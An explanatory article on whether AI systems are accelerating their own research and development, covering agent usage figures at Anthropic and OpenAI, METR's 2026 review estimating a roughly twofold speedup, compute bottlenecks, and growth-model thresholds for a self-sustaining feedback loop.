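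Ord's argument makes the most extreme forecasts less likely, but it doesn't imply that self-improvement would be slow. He points out that a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress every year without an explosion. Growth can also accelerate for a long time without heading towards infinity on any particular date, as when a monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% and then to 30%.

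These cases would be hard to tell apart while the process is under way, because small differences in the exponents near the dividing line lead to very different outcomes, and the available measurements are rough. Even precise measurements over a few years couldn't settle which case applies, since growth can look explosive and later hit a limit, or look too weak and later strengthen. Ord suggests that AI companies should report their generation times, particularly for training new models, because these show how much more the loop could speed up.

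## Is such a feedback loop visible in AI laboratories?

Part of the feedback loop is visible. AI companies now give agents a large share of their research work, and an outside review in November 2026 concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But this doesn't show that AI could keep speeding up its own development without more chips and staff. Most of the figures also come from the companies, and they measure how much work the agents do more than how much that work helps.

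### How much agents do

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic also said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

The 26% comes from a scale that Epoch AI devised. At level 0, AI isn't involved. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

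The share of work that Claude leads is also different from the speedup it provides. If those tasks would have taken 26% of the staff's time and now take none, the staff would finish the same work in 74% of the time, making them 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because people have to supervise it and might not have done some of the tasks at all without agents.

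OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures running time instead. By mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If a workday is eight hours, that is about 25 agent-hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

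People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. They also needed help with long tasks. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### What comes out

According to Naam, token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. Neither number appears in the text of OpenAI's post, so he probably took them from its charts. OpenAI does write that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and that the computing available to researchers had grown significantly since 2025. Even the 1.6-fold rise may therefore be partly due to the extra computing rather than to agents.

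The 124-fold increase depends heavily on the starting point. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from near zero in February to about $50 in April and about $600 in late August. Spending isn't the same as tokens, but it shows how much the starting point matters. A rise to $600 is 120-fold from $5 but 12-fold from $50. Someone who had barely used agents could multiply their use a hundredfold without changing their research much.

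The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of output too. An agent that finds a bug before a run starts makes that experiment more useful without adding to the count. But agents can make it easy to run experiments that aren't worth running.

OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that agents can't do will take up more of the researchers' time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code. Amdahl's law describes this limit, which also applies when agents speed up a laboratory's analysis but not its experiments.

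Ordinary software shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. A company that writes code nearly three times as fast still has to decide what to build and check that it works. A research laboratory has to do both and also wait for experiments.

It has become harder to measure accurately how much AI speeds up programmers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run trials that compare how long developers take with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that its latest data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the developers who benefit most from AI, which would make the speedup look too small.

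Surveys probably have the opposite bias. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026 and by 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had in mind earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

### Experiments need chips

Adding more agents doesn't give a laboratory more chips, and researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

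Running the agents also takes chips. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. If it keeps growing, the agents will compete for chips with the experiments they are meant to design.

OpenAI's security restrictions provide some evidence that chips are scarce. In August, it limited its Astra model to more secure systems, and the computing used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If OpenAI had been short of ideas instead of chips, more of the freed chips would probably have stood idle.

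Economists disagree about how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing. They describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *s*. Suppose labour *L* and computing *K* are equally important and produce research effort

$$R = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{s-1}{s}.$$

If *s* is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. If it is above 1, enough labour can overcome any shortage. The difference is huge when labour becomes very cheap:

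| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *s* from four companies' data for 2014 to 2024, and their two models gave opposite results. Labour and computing were substitutes in the first (*s* above 1) but complements in the second (*s* below 1), which accounts for how large the leading AI models have become. If a company gets ten times as many chips while the leading AI models come to need ten times as much computing to train, it can run many more small experiments but no more full-sized ones. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small AI models.

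Researchers with more time can plan experiments more carefully and stop bad runs early. Eth and Davidson argue in their Forethought paper that a fixed supply of chips and long training times would slow the feedback loop but wouldn't necessarily stop it.

However, some improvements only pay off in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability is

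$$C = \min(A, T)\times T,$$

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training computing. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more computing. Past progress did favour large models, but this may be because companies kept building larger ones and looked for methods that suited them. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might look for different methods.

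### How fast the models are improving

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

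The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a speedup of 1.9 times on this index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had previously published lower numbers. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the Haiku 5.5 card about 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anyone who looked only at the public models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump when Mythos came out.

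METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, but called this estimate very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The speedup from AI itself would then be about 1.7 times, less than the full doubling.

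The speedup may also be smaller than it looks. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may be improving faster than the rest, and METR noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A laboratory can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI researchers. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies started training models to reason before answering. Another new training method could have a similar effect.

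Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He also said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. METR criticised Anthropic on one point, finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

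Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's overall pace.

Estimates differ on how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. When staff reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the pace would double if researchers really worked five times as fast. If the pace follows a power law, a 12-fold gain makes progress 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 2.9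 times as fast on Redwood's. METR's estimate lies between these two figures, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible estimate.

The companies believe the loop has begun. Dario Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said that AI was already accelerating AI development, but it reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs its successor without human help, which Anthropic said it didn't have. METR's review supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research. It also found that Anthropic's staff use AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish's summary of the review, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

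### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of people and chips stopped growing. Their answer is a version of the growth model with three links:

- Research effort improves the software. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so research effort has to double each time the software doubles in efficiency to keep progress steady.
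- Better software makes models more capable. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index.
- More capable models add to research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, which takes about 15% per point.

To see how close the third link is, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4<sup>1/16</sup> per point, or about 9%. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by less than 50%, so progress would slow if the numbers of people and chips stopped growing.

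This probably overstates the loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it describes staff who used Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The gain also applies only to human work, while research needs computing too. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, the 9% falls to about 3%, a fifth of what the loop needs. Naam's own calculation also shows the loop to be five to ten times too weak.

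The threshold is also uncertain. The estimate that software efficiency triples each year covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole training process, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point. The 9% would then be enough, though the 3% still wouldn't.

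They also think the loop is getting stronger. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 16 points hides such recent changes. The polls at Anthropic suggest how quickly this might change. If the newest internal model really makes staff twice as productive as Mythos 5 did, research effort would rise by about 26%, with labour's share set at a third. That would meet the 15% threshold only if the new model were less than two points ahead of Mythos 5.

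In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calculation very loose and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. When METR reviewed Anthropic, it likewise found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

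An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and that agents can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the computing for that process to nothing, training still needs half as much as before. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to robots that help pick apples, but so far only the low-hanging ones.

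METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that each further 1% took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already highly optimised. People would have achieved a speedup of about 4% for $10,000, but the agents made only small contributions. They might do better on software that people have worked on less.

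The limit on chips may loosen over time, because better models earn companies more money to spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate, slower feedback loop. It could keep progress accelerating even if agents alone couldn't, but only as fast as companies can raise money and build data centres. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

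AI companies already have much of the data needed for a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their software is becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and agents. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would show directly how far one can replace the other. The experiment would be expensive, so a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.
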